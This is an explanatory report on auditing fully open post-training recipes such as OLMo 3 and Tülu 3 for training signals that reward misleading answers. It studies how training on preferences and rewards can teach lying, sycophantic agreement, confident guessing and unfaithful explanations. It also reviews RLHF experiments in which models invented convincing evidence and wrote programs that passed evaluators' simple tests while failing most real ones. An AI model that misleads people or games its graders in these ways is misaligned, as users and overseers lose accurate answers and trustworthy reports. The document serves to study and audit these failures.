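# Auditing open post-training recipes for incentives that teach language models to mislead

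## Post-training and what a fully open recipe releases

Developers first train a large language model to predict text. They feed it trillions of words and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives a higher probability to the word that comes next. The resulting model can continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or decline requests. Developers add those abilities in post-training, which covers all the training after this first stage. During post-training, the model imitates example answers, learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, and receives rewards for answers that pass a check.

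In each of these steps, a person or a program decides which answers are good, and the model learns from any errors in those decisions. If whoever compares two answers tends to favour the more confident or flattering one, training makes such answers more likely, whether or not they are true. To study this directly, researchers need to see the examples, comparisons and checks, which the companies with the most capable models keep private. Outsiders therefore work on a few models whose makers publish nearly everything, above all the OLMo models and the Tülu recipe from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle.

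### From text predictor to assistant

OLMo 3 7B Instruct, a chat model with seven billion weights, went through every training stage that matters here, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each one.

The team pretrained the model on 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of crawled text and academic PDFs converted to plain text. The text itself supplies the right answer, the next token, so there is no grader at this stage.

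Mid-training continues in the same way on a smaller and more selective collection, here 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. The team included instruction data and thinking traces (the step-by-step reasoning that some models write out before an answer) to prepare the model for post-training. An auditor who looks only at post-training data will therefore miss assistant-like text that the model has already been trained on. Training on a further 50 billion tokens lets the model handle longer documents.

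Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Other models, called teachers, wrote most of these answers. OLMo 3 7B Instruct started from the SFT checkpoint of its sibling OLMo 3 Think, which had trained on about 2.27 million examples with reasoning traces, many of them from the open-weight models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Instruct then had a second round of SFT on about 2.15 million examples without traces. About 300,000 of the prompts in this second set come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. The team replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers in older datasets with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Before SFT, programs discard teacher answers that fail test cases or break a formal constraint in the prompt, such as a word limit, but nothing grades the model's own answers during SFT.

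Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. OLMo 3's Instruct mixture draws on 259,922 prompts. The grader at this stage is whatever decided which answer was better. In OLMo 3, that was sometimes a language model and sometimes a rule based on which model wrote each answer.

Last comes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to one prompt and a program scores each of them. For mathematics, the program compares the result with a reference answer and pays 1 or 0. For code, it runs test cases. For instruction-following, it runs functions that check the constraints in the prompt, and pays 1 only if the answer meets all of them. The training algorithm then compares each answer with its siblings. If $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, its advantage is

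$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G),$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in the group. If two answers out of eight pass, the mean is 0.25, each passing answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each failing answer has −0.25. Training makes the tokens of the passing answers more probable and those of the failing answers less so. Ettinger and colleagues also dropped the customary penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so nothing in the objective pulls the model back to its earlier behaviour.

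Only some of the rewards in this stage of OLMo 3 are verifiable. Of the 171,950 prompts for the Instruct model, 49,950 (about 29 percent) are general chat. For these, Alibaba's language model Qwen3 32B scores each answer between 0 and 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer. An answer to an open-ended question can therefore earn reward by appearing good when Qwen3 scores it.

The benchmark scores give a rough idea of what each stage contributes. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the 7B model scored 6.7 after SFT, 23.5 after preference tuning and 44.3 after reinforcement learning. On AlpacaEval, where a language-model judge compares chat answers with those of a reference model, the same three checkpoints scored 21.8, 43.3 and 40.9. Most of the change in the AlpacaEval score thus came from the preference pairs. AlpacaEval measures how a judge rates answers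 and is a poor measure of accuracy, which is a reason to examine the pairs closely.

### The loss in preference tuning

Both Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 do their preference tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO). An older method first trains a reward model, a separate network that gives higher scores to chosen answers than to rejected ones, and then trains the language model to score well with it. DPO skips the separate network and works on the pairs directly. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, write it as an objective to maximise; with the sign turned round, it is a loss to minimise:

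$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_c) - s(y_r)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad \text{where } s(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected answer, and $\mathcal{D}$ the dataset of such pairs, over which $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to the whole answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference copy, usually the model after SFT. The score $s(y)$ therefore measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since preference tuning began. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The positive number $\beta$ scales the comparison. When $\beta$ is large, a small shift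 away from the reference counts as a clear separation, so the model stays closer to where it started.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. Before training, the model and its reference copy assign the same probability to each answer, so $s$ is zero for both answers, $\sigma(0)$ is one half, and the loss on any pair is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the expression inside $\sigma$ rises to 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626.

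The formula has no term for truth. Only the labels indicate which answer is better, and the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers. The loss can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls more. The model learns whatever consistently separates chosen from rejected answers across the dataset, including features that nobody meant to teach.

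Length is the best-known feature of this kind. Language-model judges tend to rate longer answers higher, so a model can learn to be long-winded. Lambert and colleagues used a variant of DPO that divides each score $s(y)$ by the number of tokens in the answer, which should weaken the incentive to write long answers. In their trials, an early Tülu 3 checkpoint started with a benchmark average of 55.7. Ordinary DPO lowered it to 55.2, and the best setting of the length-normalized variant raised it to 57.3.

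### Where the preference pairs come from

For Tülu 3, a language model labelled most of the preference pairs. For each prompt, Lambert and colleagues drew four models at random from a pool of open and proprietary ones and collected an answer from each. For some prompts, one answer came from the Tülu model after SFT, which improved the results. GPT-4o, a proprietary OpenAI model, then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest mean rating became the chosen one, and a random pick from the lower-rated answers became the rejected one. A plain mean lets a gain in helpfulness offset a loss in honesty, an issue covered in the next section. OLMo 2, OLMo 3's predecessor, used the same kind of pipeline.

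For OLMo 3, Ettinger and colleagues built most of their preference data with delta learning, a method from earlier work by Geng and colleagues. For every prompt, a strong model writes the chosen answer and a weak model writes the rejected one. In OLMo 3, the strong model is Qwen3 32B and the weak one is Qwen3 0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many weights. No judge evaluates either answer, so the method assumes that the larger model's answer is better often enough for the contrast to be useful.

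An experiment on a development version of the 7B Think model shows the appeal of this approach. After SFT, the model had a benchmark average of 70.3. Further SFT on the chosen answers alone lowered it to 64.5, probably because those answers were weaker than the ones the model had already trained on. DPO on the same chosen answers, paired with rejected answers from the 0.6B model, raised the average to 72.9. The improvement therefore came from the contrast between the chosen and rejected answers.

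The drawback is that the contrast includes every difference between a large and a small Qwen model. Ettinger and colleagues found that the larger model writes longer answers. At the 80th percentile, the chosen answer was 564 tokens longer than the rejected one, and models trained on these pairs became verbose. They then filtered the chat and multi-turn pairs so that the two answers differed by at most 100 tokens. They caught the problem because length is easy to count and verbose answers are easy to notice. A difference in how readily the two models defer to a user, or in how confidently they state a guess, would enter the training signal in the same way and be much harder to see.

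Besides delta-learning pairs, the Instruct mixture contains pairs judged by GPT-4.1, which replaced GPT-4o. The team first tried to modernise the Tülu pipeline with a better judge and a better pool of models, but this gave an average of 55.4, against 55.5 for the old OLMo 2 preference data. They suspected that the answers had become uniformly good and offered too little contrast. They then made sure that the judge always saw some answers from weak models, and used the worst answer as the rejected one instead of a random lower-rated one. The average rose to 57.4. Delta-learning pairs alone reached 57.6 and the two sources together 60.4, so each seems to contribute something the other lacks.

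The remaining pairs are multi-turn conversations, built from only 10,000 prompts, about 4 percent of the total. The team made half of these prompts by having a language model invent follow-up requests, and the other half by placing related questions or paraphrases before the final prompt. The two answers in a pair differ only in the last turn. They come either from GPT-4o (chosen) and GPT-3.5 (rejected) or from the two Qwen models. Neither way of making prompts is designed to produce a user who disputes a correct answer, which is when sycophantic agreement (giving up a correct answer because the user objects) usually appears. Whatever OLMo 3 learned about such users in preference tuning therefore came mostly from data about other things.

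### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

How much of this an outsider can examine depends on what the developer releases. A closed model runs only on its developer's servers, and users send it prompts through a website or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 or Alibaba's Qwen3, anyone can download the final weights, run them and train them further, but the developer keeps the training data and recipe private. A fully open recipe adds the training data, the code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), so that someone else can repeat the whole process.

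Access to data from earlier training stages matters even to researchers who study only post-training. Ettinger and colleagues point to studies in which reinforcement learning on open-weight base models raised benchmark scores as much with spurious rewards as with correct ones. One explanation is that undisclosed mid-training data contained the test questions. Without access to that data, researchers can't tell how much of a change in scores the reward caused.

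Tülu 3's post-training is fully public, but the model starts from Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data Meta has not released. Ai2 trained OLMo 3's base model itself and released the pretraining data.

| | Tülu 3 | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama 3.1, weights only | Ai2's own, with data and checkpoints for pretraining, mid-training and long-context training |
| SFT | 939,344 prompts with answers | About 2.27 million examples (7B Think) and 2.15 million (Instruct) |
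| Preference pairs | 271,409 (8B model), 334,302 (70B model) | 200,000 (Think), 259,922 (Instruct) |
| Reward model | One, with 8 billion weights | None |
| RLVR prompts | Two mathematics sets and one instruction-following set | 104,869 (Think), 171,950 (Instruct) |
| Checkers | In the training code | In the training code, with the instructions for the Qwen3 judge in the report |
| Post-training checkpoints | After SFT, after DPO and final, at 8B, 70B and 405B | After SFT, after DPO and final, for Think and Instruct |
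| Code | Training, evaluation and removal of test questions from training data | The same, plus pretraining and data processing code and training logs |

Lambert and colleagues trained the Tülu reward model, something of a side product, to compare DPO with the older method. The rewards in their RLVR stage come from programs that check the model's answers. A member of the OLMo team writes in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that all the OLMo models come with full training data, code, intermediate checkpoints, training logs and a technical report. OLMo 2's reinforcement learning was narrower than OLMo 3's, which added code and general chat prompts.

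For an auditor, the stage-by-stage checkpoints are perhaps the most convenient part. Anyone can put the same question to the model after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning, and see where the answer changes. OLMo 3.1 added another useful comparison. Ai2 published OLMo 3 on 20 November 2025 and announced OLMo 3.1 on 12 December, according to Ai2's *Olmo 3*. For the 3.1 version of the 32B Think model, the team continued the same reinforcement learning run from 750 steps to 2,300, so the two checkpoints differ only in the amount of reinforcement learning. The model's score on IFBench, a test of precise instruction-following, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while its AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

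Repeating a training stage does not reproduce exactly the same model. Lambert and colleagues ran the SFT stage of the 70B model with three random seeds, which determine random choices such as the order of the examples, and the benchmark averages were 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. If someone changes one dataset and retrains once, a difference of this size may have nothing to do with the dataset.

Frontier developers publish far less. Their main public document about a new model is the system card, which mostly reports tests of what the finished model can do, what it refuses and how it responds to attempted misuse. A system card typically names broad post-training methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but includes no prompts, preference pairs, judge instructions or intermediate checkpoints. In September 2026 Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with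 training data, code* described OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that neither release their models for download nor disclose the data and techniques behind them. Lambert and colleagues noted in November 2024 that no developer had released the post-training data for any model in the top 50 of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. A reader may learn from a system card how often a model misled people in a test, but cannot look up which comparisons or rewards favoured the misleading answers.

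### What stays closed in an open recipe

Even Ai2's recipes depend on models whose training outsiders cannot inspect. GPT-4o judged the Tülu pairs and wrote many of the SFT answers, including the mathematics solutions, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote Python programs. For OLMo 3, GPT-4.1 judged pairs and supplied answers, and several OpenAI models up to GPT-5 produced the examples of tool use. An auditor can run the Qwen and DeepSeek teachers, which are open-weight, but cannot see what they trained on. An auditor can also read every answer that GPT-4.1 contributed to the SFT mixture. If those answers often overstate certainty, the auditor can document the pattern and measure its effect on OLMo, but cannot trace its cause in GPT-4.1 because OpenAI keeps the training pipeline private.

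The owner of a proprietary judge can also withdraw it. The Tülu pipeline follows an earlier one, UltraFeedback, but Lambert and colleagues had to replace some of the models in UltraFeedback's pool, including WizardLM, because they could no longer access them. If a judge is withdrawn, its published labels remain, but researchers can no longer check how it would have scored a slightly different answer.

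Tülu 3 used GPT-4o as its judge but did not strictly need a closed model. Lambert and colleagues had five language models label the same 10,000 prompts and trained a model on each set of labels. The benchmark averages ranged from 56.6 to 57.3, with GPT-4o highest and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B at 57.2. The team chose GPT-4o because it was easy to use, cheap and fast. The averages come mostly from tests of knowledge, mathematics and code, so the similar scores do not show that the five judges rate misleading answers alike.

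Human judgement also enters when developers choose between candidate models. Ettinger and colleagues trained several candidates at each stage and based their choice partly on benchmark scores and partly on what they call "vibe tests", in which team members question a model and form an impression. For the Instruct model, they ran reinforcement learning from two DPO candidates, one with the best average score and one with slightly lower scores that had made a better impression. This selection shapes the final model much as a grader does, since it favours whatever the testers liked, but public data and code do not capture it.

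### Other public pipelines

Other projects besides Ai2 publish their recipes, but few give an auditor of post-training as much to work with. Ettinger and colleagues count Marin, which began at Stanford, the Swiss model Apertus, and K2-V2 from the LLM360 project among the fully open releases. Their comparisons include Marin as a base model, and its 32B version had not yet gone through long-context training when they wrote, so it is mainly useful for studying the earlier stages. Apertus has an instruction-tuned version with 70 billion weights, but it is weak by current standards. It scored 36.2 on the MATH benchmark and 19.9 on AlpacaEval, against 93.4 and 59.8 for OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct. An auditor who found Apertus misleading users would have to ask how much of this was due to a lack of ability.

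SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, went through SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning, so it has no reward checkers to audit. Its preference data, like OLMo 3's, pairs answers from models of different strength. A flaw found in both models could therefore come from this shared method, and the two would not count as independent cases.

The largest new release is K2 Horizon, a family of six models that the Abu Dhabi research institute IFM released on 3 September 2026. Reuters reported that the release includes weights, training data, code, methods and intermediate checkpoints, and that the biggest model has 375 billion parameters. This extends full openness to a much larger scale than OLMo 3. Its usefulness for auditing incentives to mislead depends mainly on whether the preference pairs and graders were released, which the term "training data" leaves unclear. Few academic groups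 could afford to retrain the largest model, so experiments would probably use the smaller ones.

Of Ai2's releases up to the start of December 2026, the OLMo 3 family remains the most complete subject for auditing a general chat model with public data behind every stage. Ai2's news page lists two releases from October, Olmo-core 3, a new version of its training code, and AstaBrief, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters that writes cited scientific reports. On 30 November Ai2 began a week of four releases, which range from small language models to agents for research and web navigation and a multimodal model. The small models are Olmicro, five base models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, which makes the suite well suited to studying how abilities emerge in pretraining, but its post-training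 only demonstrates that small models can improve at mathematics. Ai2 released DR Tulu 2, a research agent, on 1 December. Gigazine's *わずか40億パラメーターで100倍規模の大型AIモデルに匹敵する調査能力を備えた「DR Tulu 2」が登場* (2026) says it was trained by reinforcement learning on Qwen3.5-4B, so it is built on another developer's model, as Tülu 3 is.

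## What a dishonesty incentive is and what an audit must show

An open recipe lets an auditor examine the signals that shaped a model. Before claiming that one of them rewards misleading answers, the auditor needs a definition of "misleading" that excludes answers that are merely wrong.

### Honesty and accuracy

Suppose a model gives the wrong year for a battle because its training text contained the wrong year. The model is inaccurate, but it isn't dishonest. It would be dishonest if it gave the right year when asked plainly, but gave the same wrong year when a prompt told it to defend a politician who had misremembered the date.

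Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, based a test on this distinction. They call a model accurate when its belief matches the facts. A model lies when it makes a statement that differs from its belief in order to get someone to accept the statement as true. They leave open whether language models have beliefs in the human sense, and for the test they define a belief as the answer a model gives to a factual question when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood, provided that its answers to related questions agree.

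Each of the 1,500 examples has a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. The team also asks about the proposition three times without pressure, and adds two indirect questions if it has a yes-or-no answer. A language-model judge converts every reply into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values. The team's hand labels for 150 examples matched the automated verdicts in 86.4 percent of cases. A table in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six forms of pressure. For example, some prompts give the model private facts and encourage it to give the user a false account, and others ask it to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods.

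The ten models in the main results, all from early 2025 or before, lied in 26.6 percent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0 percent (Grok 2) of the examples. Across 27 models, the rank correlation between training compute and accuracy was 0.87, while the correlation between compute and honesty was −0.60. Larger models knew more but did not lie less, so a test of knowledge is a poor substitute for a test of honesty. For example, Lambert and colleagues report that Tülu 3 scored 55.0 at 8B and 67.6 at 70B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Ren and colleagues argue that such benchmarks mostly measure accuracy, and a larger base model should score higher on them even if it is no more honest.

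MASK also has gaps. It counts explicit falsehoods but not true statements that leave out something important. It doesn't measure intent to mislead, which the scenarios supply. A model that answers the neutral questions inconsistently is treated as having no belief, so its answer can't count as a lie. This rule excludes claims made without a consistent belief, which are one of the most common ways chatbots mislead people.

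### Four ways to mislead

An auditor therefore needs to look for misleading answers, a broader category than lies. An answer is misleading if it gives the reader a false impression of the subject, of how much the model knows, or of how the model reached its conclusion, and the model had enough information to avoid this.

Lying is the clearest case, such as when a model tells a customer that a product has no known faults even though the model's instructions mention one.

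In sycophantic agreement, the pressure comes from the user's opinion. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 408, the user replies that it should be 398, and the model apologises and agrees. When asked afresh, it says 408 again. A test for this must use objections that contain no evidence, because a model that changes its answer after a good argument has done nothing wrong. For the same reason, Ren and colleagues avoided pressure prompts that claim new evidence.

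Language models can guess confidently without any pressure to do so. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Each answer implied knowledge that the model lacked, although none contradicted a belief, since the model had no stable belief about the date.

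An unfaithful explanation gives reasons that did not produce the answer. A model might choose option C because a note in the prompt hints at it, and then present a derivation that never mentions the note. Every line of the derivation may be true, so to detect the note's influence, the auditor has to remove the note and see whether the answer changes.

These behaviours need separate tests because a training signal can encourage one without affecting the others. For example, a program that checks only the final number in a mathematics answer does not directly reward the model for explaining faithfully.

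### Defining the incentive

A dishonesty incentive is a property of the training signal that favours a misleading answer over an honest one available to the model. The signal may consist of answers to imitate, labels on preference pairs or rewards. An honest answer is available if the model could give it with the knowledge it has. "I'm not sure" is almost always available, whereas the correct answer to a question beyond the model's knowledge is not. For reinforcement learning, the condition on a prompt $x$ is

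$$\mathbb{E}[R(x, m)] > \mathbb{E}[R(x, h)],$$

where $m$ is the misleading answer, $h$ the honest one and $R$ the reward. The expectation covers whatever the model cannot know in advance, such as whether a guess will turn out to be right. Nothing in the definition refers to what the developer intended or what the model wants. Three kinds of case test whether it draws the line in a sensible place.

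A training recipe can contain a dishonesty incentive that the model never exploits. Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and the model writes "I don't know" in all eight attempts at a hard problem. Every reward is 0, so every advantage (the reward minus the group's mean) is 0 and training changes nothing. If one attempt is a lucky guess, the mean reward rises to 0.125, which gives the guess an advantage of 0.875 and each of the seven honest answers −0.125. A wrong guess gets the same reward as "I don't know", so training does not favor honesty over a wrong guess. The definition counts the checker as a dishonesty incentive in all these cases, which seems right, because a less cautious model or a longer run could lead to guessing even if this run did not. But the auditor should report the incentive and its effect separately, because reading the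 code is enough to establish that the incentive exists but provides little evidence of its effect.

A model may also learn a misleading habit that no training example shows. Suppose a teacher model that knows the facts writes a set of SFT answers, all of them true. A student model that lacks those facts can still learn to state names and dates firmly, and may do the same when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information at first lowered the rate of hallucination (plausible false statements) and later raised it. Preference pairs can have a similar effect, and a later section describes a model that became more sycophantic after training on pairs that look neutral. The definition covers such cases if "favours" applies to features as well as to individual answers. For example, a signal that consistently rewards a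 firm tone favours the misleading answer whenever that answer is the firmer of the two.

An auditor who only reads examples will miss an incentive of this kind. DPO allows another check because, as Lambert and colleagues explain, it trains an implicit reward model along with the language model. The auditor writes an honest and a misleading answer to a new prompt, then uses the checkpoints from before and after preference tuning to compute the score $s(y)$ from the previous section for each answer. If the misleading answer scores 2 and the honest one −1, preference tuning has multiplied the odds of the misleading answer relative to the honest one by $e^3$, or about 20.

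The hardest case is an honest mistake that a grader rewards. Suppose the reference answer to a problem is 12, but the correct answer is 14. If the model makes the same mistake as whoever wrote the reference answer, 12 is its honest answer, and the grader is inaccurate but creates no dishonesty incentive. If the model reliably answers 14 when asked plainly, the grader rewards it for contradicting itself. The same faulty label can therefore be harmless to a weak model's honesty but give a stronger model an incentive to be dishonest. To classify the label, the auditor has to question the checkpoint that trained on it.

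### A checker that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues explain confident guessing through the arithmetic of exams. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's best answer is correct. A checker pays 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-k$ for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1 - p)(-k) = p - k(1 - p),$$

and it exceeds 0, the score for "I don't know", exactly when

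$$p > \frac{k}{1 + k}.$$

Most checkers don't penalize wrong answers, so $k$ is 0 and answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the chance of being right, $p$, is above 0. For example, a model with a 1 in 365 chance of naming the right birthday gets more reward on average by guessing than by saying it doesn't know.

To make the model answer only when its confidence exceeds some threshold $t$, set $k/(1+k)$ equal to $t$ and solve for the penalty:

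$$k = \frac{t}{1 - t}.$$

A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the threshold of 0.75, which must be a slip, since their formula gives 3. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 40 percent sure has an expected score of 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4 if it answers, so it does better to abstain. At 80 percent, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so it should answer.

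They also propose stating the threshold in the prompt, which changes what a guess communicates. If the instructions ask for a best guess however unsure the model is, a guess misleads nobody. Guessing can mislead when the model also does it in conversations with people who assume it knows the answer. The penalty helps only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models' answers and internal activity carry some information about this, but the estimate may still be poor.

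Their argument is about evaluations, which influence how developers choose between models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, that answer may still score lower than one that contains a hallucination. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to training in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They write that rewarding only correctness often worsens calibration (the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right) and leads to more incorrect answers in other domains.

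Their remedy has the model give an answer and a numerical confidence $q$, and adds a Brier score term to the reward. The Brier score is the squared difference between $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. If the reward is correctness minus the Brier score, a model that is right with probability $p$ does best by reporting $q = p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. At $p = 0.4$ that is 0.16, whereas reporting complete certainty gives −0.2. This rule still rewards guessing, but the model maximizes its expected reward by accurately reporting how unsure it is.

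OLMo 3's mathematics checker gives a reward of 1 or 0, so the recipe's design includes an incentive to guess. Only experiments can show how much that incentive changed the model.

### A judge that averages

A preference judge can favour a misleading answer even when it detects the problem. Tülu 3 used GPT-4o to give each answer four ratings, then took the answer with the highest mean as the chosen one and a random lower-rated answer as the rejected one.

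In this example, a user asks for a short history of a village bridge, including the year it opened, which none of the four models knows. All the ratings in this table are invented.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Instruction-following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: gives a made-up year and builder | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4.00 |
| B: admits that it does not know the year and suggests the county archive | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3.75 |
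| C: writes vaguely about old bridges | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.50 |
| D: describes a different bridge | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.25 |

Answer A wins because it scores four points more than B on the first two aspects and only three fewer on the others. In one case out of three, B becomes the rejected answer, and DPO directly trains the model to prefer the invented year over the admission. In the remaining cases, B is left out of the data, but A is still the chosen answer.

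Changing the formula would fix this example. If honesty and truthfulness counted double, B would score 4.00 and A 3.67. Discarding every answer with an honesty rating below 4 would also put B first. Neither change helps much if the judge fails to detect the invention. If GPT-4o gave A a 5 for truthfulness because the year looked plausible, A would beat B by 4.33 to 4.00 even with the double weights. An auditor therefore has to examine the averaging rule and the ratings separately. With all four ratings for each answer, an auditor can easily count how often the chosen answer had the lower honesty rating. If only the labels "chosen" and "rejected" are available, someone has to rate the answers again.

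According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models inherit the preference.

### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, set out to show that ordinary training on human approval could teach a model to persuade people of wrong answers. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the older method that DPO simplifies. It usually uses a reward model that imitates human judgements.

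The researchers used two tasks. In the first, a model based on Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a passage, which averaged around 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. One version used a reward model trained on people's verdicts on such arguments, and another used a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. In the second task, a 7B coding model wrote programs. There was too little human data to train a reward model for this task, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. People in a pilot study had checked programs similarly, with a few simple tests.

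The team then hired 35 people to judge the arguments and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges evaluated outputs from before and after reinforcement learning on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had written them. They had three minutes for each argument and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. Training changed their verdicts but barely changed the correctness of the outputs.

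| Setting | Rise in approval | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

For the last column, Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Between 71 and 90 percent of the judges, depending on the setting, made more errors when judging the trained model, so the change did not come from a few gullible judges. After training, the model's arguments were more consistent, its invented evidence was more convincing, and its programs were harder to read. One program passed every test that its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's own tests.

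Wen and colleagues also trained models on a reward for actual correctness. Accuracy rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased far less than under the approval-based rewards. This comparison suggests that the flawed reward caused the larger increase.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later examined the code and found that the passage task was set up differently than the paper suggests. The reward model never received the passage, so it could not check which answer was right. The language model received only a fragment of the passage, and when the researchers had GPT-4o check these fragments, it judged 88.6 percent of those in the training set too short to answer the questions. Training under these conditions can teach a model to give convincing answers, though it can hardly teach the model to give correct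 ones.

They reran the version with the general reward model and, using the original setup, reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1 8B and had the model reason before choosing an answer, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The pattern disappeared even with the text missing, which weakens their claim that the missing text fully explains it. The newer model or the new prompts must have played some part.

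The original team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage to imitate human judges who lack the time to check a long text. The second point is somewhat persuasive, since hurried raters do reward what sounds plausible. But the 2024 paper presents its setup as a standard pipeline and mentions neither restriction.

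Chandna and colleagues ran no human study and reran only one of the three settings. They also found that about a third of the programming prompts had cut-off problem descriptions, but said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming effect. The programming result is therefore better supported than the passage results, though it depends on ten judges. By the definition above, the passage experiments certainly contained a dishonesty incentive. The dispute is over how often ordinary pipelines contain one as strong. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for feedback can create incentives to mislead, and that this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' reactions. The best-known example is the sycophancy of GPT-4o in 2025, discussed later.

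### Four levels of proof

This dispute shows that proving what made a model mislead takes much more than finding that it does. An audit can stop at any of four levels, and its conclusions should match the level it reached.

At the lowest level, the auditor shows that the behaviour exists. This requires a test that distinguishes dishonesty from ignorance and uses enough prompts to rule out a fluke. Wen and colleagues could check the model's answers against correct ones and see whether those answers misled real people, while most tests don't allow both.

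Next, the auditor finds the stage at which the behaviour appeared by giving the same test to checkpoints from before and after each stage. Wen and colleagues compared their models before and after reinforcement learning, and the public checkpoints of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 allow the same comparison for every post-training stage. The comparison does not identify which of the many datasets and settings in a stage caused the behaviour.

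To show that a component caused the behaviour, the auditor repeats the stage with only that component changed. The run that rewarded correctness comes close to this, but the main rerun by Chandna and colleagues changed the input, the model and the prompts together. The difference must also exceed what chance produces. When Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT for the 8B Tülu model with five random seeds, the benchmark averages stayed between 59.8 and 60.1, a much narrower range than for the 70B model. A shift of one point would stand out at 8B but could easily be noise at 70B. A measure of honesty will have its own spread, which the auditor has to estimate with repeated runs. This takes a lot of compute, as each of Chandna and colleagues' runs on full passages occupied eight A100 processors for about three days.

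The highest level is repetition, preferably by other people. Rerunning the original code guards against accidents and misreporting, and the simulated part of the passage result held up when this was done. Repeating the experiment with another model, a corrected dataset or a more realistic setup tests whether the finding extends beyond the original case. The passage result failed in the one such version that Chandna and colleagues tried.

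### Audits of training, behaviour and compliance

Only an audit of training is meant to connect a misleading behaviour to the signal that produced it. A behavioural evaluation such as MASK tests the finished model. It can show that a model lies under pressure and how often, and it works on closed models too. But it can't show whether the model learned the habit from preference pairs or from rewards.

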